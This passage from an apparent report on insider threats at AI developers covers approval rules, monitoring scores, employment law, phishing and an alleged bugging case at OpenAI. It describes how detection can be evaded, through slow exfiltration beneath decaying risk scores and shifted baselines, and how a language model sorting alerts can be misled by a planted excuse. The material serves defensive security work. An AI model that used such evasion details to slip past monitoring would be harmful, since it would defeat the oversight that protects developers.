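If one of 50 eligible reviewers is an accomplice and each of the others has a 5% chance of carelessly approving a bad request, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer approves it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. The accomplice contributes two percentage points and carelessness nearly five, so carelessness is the bigger risk in this example. The numbers are illustrative, but the calculation is useful for comparing different approval rules.

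| Rule for choosing reviewers | Chance that the bad request gets through |
|---|---|
| The requester picks the reviewer and knows the accomplice | 100% |
| The software picks one at random, and a refusal is final | 7% |
| The requester has no accomplice but may ask ten honest reviewers in turn | 40% |
| The software picks a new random reviewer after each refusal, up to ten in all | 52% |
| The software picks two at random, and both must approve | 0.4% |

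The 40% figure is the chance that at least one of ten honest reviewers is careless, if each has a 5% chance of being careless (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company could install an approval system and train its staff well, but still lose most of the benefit by letting people ask one reviewer after another until someone approves.

Random assignment stops the requester from choosing the reviewer, but the fourth row of the table shows that it achieves little if a refused request can go to someone new. The system therefore has to record refusals, show them to any later reviewer and limit how often someone can repeat a request. It should treat a slightly reworded request as the same one. It should also limit withdrawals, because a requester who can cancel whenever someone other than the accomplice is assigned, and who does so up to 50 times, has about a 64% chance of drawing the accomplice without any honest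 reviewer reading the request.

Recorded refusals also help the security team. Most will be due to typing errors or missing reasons, but the team should talk to anyone whose requests for the same file have been refused four times.

Random assignment works best with a large pool, but reviewers also need to understand the request, which limits who is eligible. If only five custodians are eligible and one is an accomplice, the 7% in the example becomes 24%. Thiergart and colleagues repeat federal advice to rotate approval duties so that the same people don't always work together, but rotating among five people still gives the accomplice one turn in five. For the most dangerous actions, it seems better to require approval from both a custodian and a second reviewer drawn from a larger pool.

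Two reviewers also help less if each relies on the other. If sharing the responsibility raised each reviewer's chance of being careless from 5% to 20%, the 0.4% in the table would become nearly 5%, hardly better than one attentive reviewer. Reviewers should therefore decide before seeing each other's answers.

### Reviewer fatigue

In the earlier example of delays, 200 researchers made 400 access requests a day. If 50 people share the reviewing, each handles eight requests a day, or about 2,000 a year. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, a typical reviewer will see one every 50 years. Almost anyone would start approving requests by habit. If this habit raised the chance of carelessness to 30%, a randomly assigned reviewer would let about 31% of bad requests through.

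The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals by letting software grant low-risk requests automatically. The security team can also send fake malicious requests and count how many get through. If reviewers approved 10 out of 200, that would give a rough estimate of 5% for *c*, and repeating the test would show whether they were getting worse.

Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This could leave people more time to review important changes. But Carlucci and colleagues warn that safeguards can gradually lose their independence, and that public documents don't show whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code changes. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same problems both times.

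### Emergency overrides

Sometimes there isn't time to wait for a second person. The US Air Force allows an exception to its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and specifies that war exercises don't count as emergencies.

Google lets engineers override Binary Authorization during an outage. The engineer must give a justification, and the system saves a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily checks still flag the program afterwards.

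Alerts are a reasonable safeguard when the company can undo the damage. They would not help much with model weights, because someone could steal a copy before anyone read the alert. A dishonest engineer could also cause an outage to use the override. It is hard to think of an emergency that would require one person to copy weights out of the company's network, so that action probably shouldn't have an override.

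Most real emergencies call for stopping something. A company can let any one engineer on duty suspend an account, block a transfer or restore the last approved prompt, and require two people to reverse it. A mistaken stop wastes some working time but doesn't release anything. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for expanding an AI model's internal deployment but none for reducing it.

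### Who controls the approval system

Whoever administers the approval software could add a friend to the list of reviewers, approve requests from a second account or turn off the approval requirement. Administrators can often alter logs too, as Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) points out.

At Google, changing a service's approval rules is a code change that needs review. But Google grants rare exceptions, some of which turn Binary Authorization off entirely for a service. An insider might therefore find it easier to get an exception than to defeat the check.

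The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 information covers ways to defeat the safeguards against unauthorized detonation. An AI developer could bar the people who maintain its approval software from approving requests for model weights, and send the logs to a system that those people can't edit.

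A chief executive might be able to get around a joint-approval rule without tampering with the software, since few employees would refuse a request from someone who can fire them. The commentator Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. For joint approval, that would probably mean having at least one approver whom only the board can fire.

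## Monitoring employees, and what the law allows

A company relies on monitoring for most ordinary actions because it can't require a second approval every time someone opens a file. It records what people do on its systems and looks for signs of theft, leaks or tampering. Data loss prevention (DLP) software logs, flags or blocks transfers of sensitive data. Behavioral analytics flags user activity that departs from a baseline.

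### One upload, from log to interview

Duarte, a hypothetical researcher, uploads 40 gigabytes of test results to an outside storage folder at 11:40 on a Thursday night. Software on her laptop records her account, the files, their size, the destination and the time, and sends the record to a central log.

The DLP software checks the upload against rules about content, such as a project's code name or the hash of a protected file, and rules about size or destination. It would have blocked the upload if the files had matched the company's model weights. Duarte's files match nothing protected, but one rule flags every upload over 10 gigabytes. Employees can easily evade content rules by changing the content. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding did this at Google by pasting text into a notes app and saving it as a PDF.

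The analytics software then calculates how unusual the upload is for Duarte. A common measure is the z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

*x* is the day's value, *μ* is her average, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much her days vary. One enormous transfer would distort an ordinary average, so the software uses the logarithm of each day's total. Duarte typically sends out about 500 megabytes a day, which has a base-10 logarithm of 2.7, and *σ* is 0.5. Thursday's 40,000 megabytes have a logarithm of 4.6, so *z* is (4.6 − 2.7) / 0.5, or 3.8. If her days followed a bell curve, she would have a day like Thursday about once every 14,000 days. But real work is much less regular, and a deadline could produce such a day every few months.

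Because each flag is weak evidence, the software combines several into a risk score. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, describes one method. Each signal has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. The software reduces it according to *f*, the number of times a day that the rule behind it fires, and adds the result to the person's score:

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)(1 − *w*)

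| Signal | *s* | *f* | *w* | Duarte's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload over 10 gigabytes | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Far above her own baseline | 0.9 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| A destination she has never used | 0.6 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Canale's software alerts an analyst when the score reaches 0.7 and at least two signals agree, as happens with Duarte's upload. The score halves every six hours, so a thief who produced one of these signals every few days would never trigger an alert.

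On Friday morning the analyst checks for information that isn't in the log. Duarte's team has an agreement with a university, and a paper was due that day. This explains the upload's size and timing, but not why she used an unapproved folder. The analyst calls and asks what the upload was for, without accusing her. Duarte says the university's server was down. Her manager confirms it, she moves the files, and the analyst closes the case. If her story had proved false, the analyst would have passed the case to investigators.

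The analyst could also exempt uploads to this university from alerts. That would save time, but it would also give anyone on the team an unmonitored way to send data out of the company.

### How many alerts analysts can read

Canale tested several methods on the CERT dataset, an artificial set of computer records for a company of about 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious insiders. The last column of the table applies his results to a company of 5,000, assuming false alarms grow in proportion to staff, each takes 15 minutes to check, and an analyst spends six hours a day checking them.

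| Method | Insiders caught | False alarms a day, about 1,000 staff | Analysts needed for 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal baselines, every alert read | 89% | 291 | 61 |
| Personal baselines, only the highest scores read | 53% | 10 | 2 |
| Combined risk scores | 46% | 1.5 | Less than 1 |
| Combined risk scores that also spread to linked accounts and devices | 47% | 5.4 | 1 |

Hardly any company would hire 61 people to read alerts that are nearly all false, so in practice companies would have to accept missing about half the insiders. Reading only the highest baseline scores did slightly better than the more elaborate methods, though it raised more false alarms. But Canale used the correct answers to find the cutoff for those scores, and a real security team wouldn't have them.

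Attacks become harder to detect as a company grows. In Canale's simulation, modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, one method caught 62% of attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. When the simulated company became ten times larger and the limit stayed the same, the method caught 32%.

### Why good scores on synthetic data prove little

Companies rarely release records of their employees' activity, so most researchers use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 32.8 million activities in the dataset's most popular version, of which 7,316 are abnormal.

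Recent scores on the CERT dataset look impressive. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports cutting false alarms from about 80 a day to 6, but wrongly describes CERT as data from a real enterprise. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on a different version of CERT. The best scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

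Glasser and Lindauer, who helped make the CERT data, warned against reading much into such scores. In *Bridging the Gap*, they explain that they simulated each employee's friendships, personality and job satisfaction, then inserted attacks written with the help of counterintelligence experts. In one attack, an employee becomes unhappy after layoffs in their group, starts arriving late and uploads documents to Dropbox. If a detector learns from this data to flag late arrivals, it has learned an assumption that the programmers put in. Glasser and Lindauer say the data can at best confirm that a detector finds threats consistent with their own model of insiders.

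The CERT data also differs from an AI developer's. Seven percent of its employees are malicious, compared with 0.2% in the company imagined earlier, where 10 of 5,000 employees become thieves. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), CERT contains no chat threads or descriptions of code changes, which take up much of an engineer's day.

Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate how realistic the records seemed. CERT averaged 1.78 out of 5, partly because its emails are mostly meaningless combinations of words. Records from a contest among real students averaged 4.25, and the researchers' own synthetic dataset averaged 4.20. The researchers had an interest in making CERT look bad, but they also found that detectors trained on CERT typically flagged all the innocent activity in their dataset.

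Detection is even harder with real records. Canale ran the methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which testers posed as intruders. Personal baselines caught 37% of the 169 intrusions but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, the only success was a single alert that covered 19 of the intrusions. This was a hard test, because logins were the only records available, and an intruder with a stolen password may behave differently from an employee.

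Detectors also do badly on kinds of attack they weren't tuned to catch. In Canale's simulation, a system tuned on 16 kinds of attack caught 97% of those attacks, but only 30% of attacks from ten kinds written later. An insider who has read the company's security rules could choose a new kind of attack.

In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted invented attacks into records of real people's work. The innocent activity is therefore realistic, but researchers still have to guess how an insider would behave.

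### Why researchers are hard to baseline

Baselines work best for jobs that are much the same every day. If a payroll clerk who usually opens 30 files each morning opens 3,000, the change stands out. But AI researchers routinely move huge files, start training runs before bed and check them at 3 a.m. They also open other teams' code and data to see whether any of it might be useful, which looks much like what a spy would do. Some leave AI agents working under their accounts all night.

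AI researchers' work changes suddenly. A researcher who moves from studying safety to preparing a release will use different servers and files, and work with different colleagues, within a week. Monitoring software could compare researchers with their colleagues instead of with their own past behavior, but a team of six people doing six different things is a poor basis for comparison.

Insiders can also shift their own baselines. If Duarte had uploaded about 5 gigabytes a day for two months, her average logarithm would have risen to 3.7. With the same *σ*, Thursday's 40 gigabytes would then have scored only 1.8. Uploading a two-page note on an unpublished training method would hardly change the day's total.

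Alerts tied to the asset rather than the employee avoid some of these difficulties. Hardly anyone needs to copy a full set of weights to a new location, so alerts for every such copy would be rare and worth reading, whoever made it. A decoy file that nobody needs for their work can serve the same purpose, although researchers may open it out of curiosity.

### Using language models to find leakers and sort alerts

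OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarizes a report by the news site The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to this version of ChatGPT, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

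The investigators who identified Klaus Fuchs matched details in a text against what each suspect could have known or done. A language model can do this in minutes for thousands of employees. But if a journalist combined details from three people, perhaps none of them had access to everything in the article, and the only employee who did could be innocent.

Language models can also sort security alerts. In Canale's tests, Google's Gemini models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but also dismissed enough real alerts to remove 31% to 44% of the attacks already detected from the analysts' queue. Attackers could mislead the models with a plausible excuse, such as a note saying a team had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent repair. The results improved when a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts to analysts and let the model close the rest only when it was confident. The model then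 lost no detected attacks in three simulated runs and four of the 128 detected in three later runs.

### American law

Federal law lets private employers monitor a great deal. The Wiretap Act forbids intercepting messages as people send them but allows it if one party consents, and employers get that consent through a policy that staff accept. The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorized access to messages held by a service but exempts whoever provides the service. A company can therefore usually read mail on its own system, but it can't use a password saved on a work laptop to read an employee's personal Gmail. California also requires everyone on a confidential call, including people outside the company, to consent before anyone records it.

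The National Labor Relations Act protects most employees who discuss pay or working conditions together or petition management, even if they have no union. It doesn't cover supervisors. An employer may keep ordinary security logs, but it may not spy on staff because they are organizing, or give them the impression that it is doing so. A search for a leaker could easily turn up messages about a petition, and the company would need to keep these away from the managers criticized in the petition.

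Since 2023, California's privacy law has given employees of larger companies the same rights as customers. The company must tell them what it collects and why. They can ask for a copy of their data and ask the company to correct or delete it, although the company can keep what it needs for security.

On September 30, 2026, California added limits on workplace AI. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

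It's unclear how much security software SB 947 covers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill covers "scoring", which would seem to include Duarte's score of 0.75. But the analysis also cites an existing definition that appears to exclude antivirus and access-management tools. A company that investigates before it disciplines anyone would probably comply either way.

Another of the new laws, AB 1883, restricts AI tools that detect or predict an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. HR Dive notes that the law doesn't ban workplace surveillance tools in general.

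### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers monitoring as well as background checks. The usual legal basis for security monitoring is the company's legitimate interest, which it must weigh against employees' privacy. The company must tell staff what it collects and, before starting any systematic monitoring, assess the risks to them in writing. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

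The leading court case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. In 2007 a Romanian company recorded about a week of messages that an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, had sent from a work account, including intimate messages to his fiancée. The company dismissed him for personal use of its equipment. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. He had known that the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

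The court held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It told national courts to ask whether the employer gave notice, how much it read, what reason it had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what happened to the employee as a result. It did not ban secret monitoring outright, and in 2019 it accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket whose managers had good reason to suspect theft.

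German courts apply similar reasoning strictly. In 2017 the Federal Labor Court ruled that an employer had acted unlawfully by recording a web developer's every keystroke and taking regular screenshots without concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct. The court also refused to let the employer use the evidence.

German staff can also elect a works council, which represents employees within a company. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. If a company uses the technology without approval, a court may order it to stop.

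Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, so it doesn't cover AI that infers someone's mood from the words of a message.

The Act also treats AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behavior as high-risk. Employers will have to arrange human oversight, keep logs, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment systems.

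### The same program in San Francisco and Munich

Suppose that an AI developer wants to run one monitoring program in both cities, and that its Munich staff have elected a works council.

| Part of the program | San Francisco | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Logging who copies model weights | Allowed with notice | Easy to justify, but the works council must agree |
| Scoring everyone against a personal baseline | Allowed with notice | Needs a written risk assessment and the council's agreement; AI Act duties probably apply from December 2027 |
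| Searching all work messages for a leaker | Usually allowed on the company's own systems | Hard to justify without a concrete suspicion and a narrow search |
| Recording every keystroke | Usually allowed with notice | Unlawful without a concrete suspicion |
| Using AI to detect anger in written messages | Restricted by AB 1883 | Outside the AI Act's emotion ban, but hard to justify under the GDPR |
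| Dismissing someone because of a high score | A person must corroborate the decision from July 2027 | The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and the company must consult the council before any dismissal |

The company could launch most of the program in San Francisco within weeks, but negotiations in Munich could take months. If the Munich engineers can access the same weights in the meantime, a thief there would face less scrutiny. The company could delay their access or start by logging access to the weights, which is the easiest part of the program to justify in either city and probably the most useful.

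### Whether monitoring lowers trust or causes rule-breaking

*The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of workers. Monitored staff were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and performed no better. They also broke rules slightly more often, but the correlation was 0.09, so monitoring accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Part of that correlation may exist because employers have more reason to monitor staff who already misbehave.

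In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues tested whether surveillance causes people to cheat more. They gave about 200 American workers a task on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers argue that surveillance made people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

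Monitoring can reduce theft, though. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Measured theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose. The software flagged specific suspicious transactions, which is closer to an alert on copied weights than to recording everything someone types. None of these studies involved AI researchers or theft on the scale of a frontier model, so they are weak evidence about whether monitoring would push anyone toward serious crime.

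Meta's experience suggests that broad recording can quickly anger technical staff. In 2026 the company tracked employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to get training data for its AI, not to catch insiders. *Facebook employee data exposed in Meta's own surveillance program* (Bellamy, 2026) reports that about 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta paused it in June after sensitive data became visible to the whole company. The data included private conversations and information about people's performance.

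A security team's records could leak in the same way, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which engineers are in debt, quarreling with a manager or under suspicion. The monitoring software may also share data with outsiders. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers logged 121 instances of nine monitoring products passing workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. A developer should therefore guard its monitoring records about as carefully as its unreleased models, and delete those it no longer needs.

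## Insider-risk programs, staff training and incident response

An insider-risk program is the staff, rules and procedures a company uses to combine what different departments know about an employee and decide what to do about it. Computer logs show what an employee did, but often not why. In the fictional case of Kessler, an engineer who stole model weights, human resources and the security team each knew some of the relevant facts but never shared them with each other.

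### Who sees what, and when a case opens

Since 2012, the US government has required agencies that handle classified information to run insider-risk programs. Its minimum standards call for a senior official in charge, a central office that can draw on personnel, security and computer records, and awareness training within 30 days of getting access and every year afterwards. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) recommends that private employers also form a team from several departments.

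Giving the whole team every record would invite gossip and create a file worth stealing. A workable arrangement would limit which records each participant can see.

| Participant | What they see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | Colleagues' reports and serious alerts, with names | Whether to propose a case |
| Security analyst | Logs related to the alert | Whether an ordinary explanation fits |
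| Human resources | Personnel records, shared only for an open case | What support or discipline to offer |
| Lawyer | The reason for the case and the planned searches | Whether the searches are legal and narrow enough |
| The employee's manager | Questions about the employee's work | Whether the work explains the activity |

A case should be based on conduct that affects something worth protecting. Someone's birthplace or opinions about AI would never be a sufficient reason to open one. On their own, Kessler's fights with colleagues would be a matter for the manager, and the request for an unreleased model would only call for asking why Kessler needed it. The fights, the request and the skipped security course together would probably justify a case. The case manager would write down the reason, list the records the team may search and set a date on which the case closes unless the lawyer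 renews it.

In Kessler's case, the team might have been able to withdraw the access after asking the manager one question, without accusing anyone. If the report had concerned the head of security, it would have needed to go to someone else, such as a board member.

### Why colleagues stay silent

An insider-risk program can fail because staff don't fully report what they see. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups until his arrest in 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence his job didn't require. Three of them knew they should report it but deliberately held back details, and some feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of the three would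 probably have shortened the leak by months.

Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) found similar reluctance in *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, a PERSEREC study of US agencies. Employees were willing to report a colleague for passing secrets to a foreigner, but not for drinking too much. They couldn't see how a private problem affected security, and they didn't want to damage a career over it.

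People also look to each other to decide whether something is wrong. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. An office is a different setting, but ten people who have all watched Kessler pick fights could easily take one another's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

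Fear of a superior's reaction can also keep employees from reporting concerns. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. The sample was small and the concerns were mostly ordinary workplace problems, but a suspicion about a colleague is probably harder to raise than a complaint about a project.

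These findings suggest that a developer should ask for reports of specific acts, such as borrowing a colleague's hardware key or asking someone to turn off a log. It should also tell staff what happens after a report, so that if the first step is usually a quiet question, they know this before deciding whether to report. Staff should have a choice of channels, including one outside their own management, and the company should tell them afterwards that it looked into the matter. An anonymous channel helps frightened people, but it should let the company ask follow-up questions, because most first reports leave something out.

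More reports will also mean more mistaken ones. Some will come from a grudge or a dislike of foreigners, so the person taking a report should ask what the reporting employee saw and when, and disregard guesses about the accused colleague's motive. Reports about the company's own conduct need a separate channel, because the insider-risk team works for the company.

### Helping an employee in trouble

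Many large employers pay an outside firm to offer staff confidential counseling and advice on debt or divorce. A developer could add emergency loans, paid leave and a temporary move to less sensitive work. Kessler might have used any of these.

Employees won't use counseling services if they expect the counselor to inform the security team. The counseling firm should therefore tell the company only how many people it helped, with narrow exceptions such as a threat of violence. The company will miss some warning signs this way, but it would miss most of them anyway if employees hid their problems.

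People's fear of losing access if they ask for help can far exceed the real risk. According to the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, officials decided about 5.4 million clearance cases from 2012 to 2020 and denied or revoked only 62 clearances solely because of a psychological condition. An AI developer could tell its staff how many people asked for help and how many of them permanently lost access because of it.

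### What developers have committed to

The main public commitments leave out many of the insiders who could do the most damage.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and risk reports | Theft by employees who have no authorized route to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have such a route or can request one |
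| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Least privilege, multi-factor login, monitoring and incident response for its more dangerous models | Which insiders these measures should be able to stop |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Security aligned with a RAND level that depends on the model's abilities | Insiders, for models that need only SL2 |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A security goal that includes insider threats, background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights, and training in reporting | Companies that haven't signed |

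Anthropic introduced its exclusion in May 2025, about a week before it activated the security standard, and was explicit about whom it excluded. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that the exclusion substantially weakened the standard because many technical employees may have some access to systems that process weights.

Google DeepMind's framework excludes insiders less obviously. For models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it recommends SL2, which RAND defined without insider threats. It recommends SL3 or higher for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google may well protect the SL2 models against its own staff, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

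All three companies have signed the EU code, which has the most extensive written requirements but lets them replace its listed measures with others that achieve the same goals. A signatory that discovers a serious security breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days. California's SB 53 is narrower, since stolen weights count as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

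Vague wording is common in these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers on 65 criteria, most of them unrelated to insiders. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate", and some weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so outsiders have little assurance that anyone checks whether these companies keep their promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may give lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

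### How outsiders deceive AI staff

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up access or information. Its most common form is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake website.

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group probably based in China, had sent phishing emails to the work and personal accounts of OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with an error and attached a file that would have installed spyware. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages to work accounts before anyone saw them. A company can't filter personal accounts in the same way, and many people read work and personal email on the same phone.

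False recruiters work more slowly. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China in the United States, advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 résumés, mostly from American military and government staff with clearances. His handlers told him to find out whether his targets disliked their jobs or had money troubles. He then paid some of them to write reports. AI researchers often hear from real recruiters and expect technical questions in interviews, so they would have trouble noticing when a question about their work goes too far. A simple rule would be to discuss only published work with anyone outside the company.

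Software can now imitate a colleague's face and voice. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were all fake, and the employee sent about $25 million to the criminals' accounts. At an AI developer, an impostor might ask for a file or an urgent approval instead of money. The employee should hang up and contact the colleague through the company directory. Requiring two people to approve a request also helps, since the impostor would have to fool both.

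### Whether phishing training works

Companies often test staff with fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Large field trials have found that these lessons do very little.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, randomly assigned about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system to different lessons or to none, and sent them ten fake phishing emails over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and more than half of employees clicked at least once. The content of the email mattered much more than the training. About 2% clicked on a request to update a password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

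One reason for the weak result is that about three-quarters of those who saw a lesson spent a minute or less on it. People who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Two other large studies were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that people who got a lesson after clicking became more likely to click again, possibly because the lesson made them feel protected. Rozema and Davis (2025) tested about 12,500 employees of an American financial technology company and found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. None of these organizations was an AI developer. Engineers at AI developers may know more about computers, though hospital staff also include many highly educated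 people.

Even the 1.7-point improvement would not help much against an attacker who needs only one victim. If a phishing email goes to 20 researchers and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the overall chance is still 82%.

The same arithmetic helps defenders when employees report phishing emails. If each of the 20 has a 10% chance of reporting the email promptly, there is an 88% chance that at least one does, and the security team can then delete it from the other inboxes. Lain and colleagues found that employees with a reporting button kept using it throughout the study, often within minutes of receiving an email. Training people to report quickly therefore seems a better use of time than training them never to click. Cruel tests could undermine this, because people who feel tricked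 by the security team may not want to contact it. In 2020 the web company GoDaddy apologized after sending its staff a phishing test that offered a $650 holiday bonus.

### Hardware security keys

A hardware key can protect even an employee who has typed a password into a fake site. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a secret tied to that site's address. At each login, the browser passes the address to the key, which signs a one-time challenge. If the employee is on a fake site with a slightly different address, the key won't produce a signature that the real site accepts. A six-digit login code isn't tied to an address, so a fake site can collect it and immediately enter it on the real one.

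Google published a comparison in 2019, based on attempts to take over its users' accounts.

| Extra check at login | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who choose hardware keys may be unusually careful, so the figures may overstate how much the keys help. But companies have also found that the keys protect against phishing. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. In 2022 attackers sent text messages to at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare, and three typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers couldn't log in because they didn't have the employees'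 hardware keys.

Security keys don't protect a laptop already infected with spyware, or stop a researcher from explaining a training method to someone posing as a recruiter. An attacker may also phone the company's help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a key, and ask for a replacement. The help desk should require an in-person visit or confirmation from someone who knows the employee before issuing one. With that check in place, a key costing about $50 probably improves account security more than years of phishing training.

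### The recorder at OpenAI

When a developer discovers a possible insider threat, it has to protect its secrets without destroying evidence or punishing the wrong person. A response plan should specify who can suspend access at any hour, who preserves the logs and who calls the police. OpenAI faced these choices in the autumn of 2026.

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans there, and that Alfozan had no authority to use the room.

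| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI or prosecutors |
|---|---|
| About September 28 | Alfozan plugged the recorder into the back of a television |
| September 30 | OpenAI staff found it |
| September 30 to October 9 | OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access in stages while the FBI investigated |
| October 5 | Alfozan entered the room again and looked behind the television |
| October 9 | OpenAI dismissed him and the FBI arrested him |

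A specialist team found the recorder while sweeping the room (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). It was encrypted and had its own way of sending out data, so monitoring the company's network might not have revealed it. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out where the recorder came from and which employee had planted it (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026), but outsiders can't tell how much the models contributed.

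OpenAI says it restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The company hasn't published the date of each step, so it's unclear whether Alfozan was already on leave on October 5 or which parts of the office were closed to him that day.

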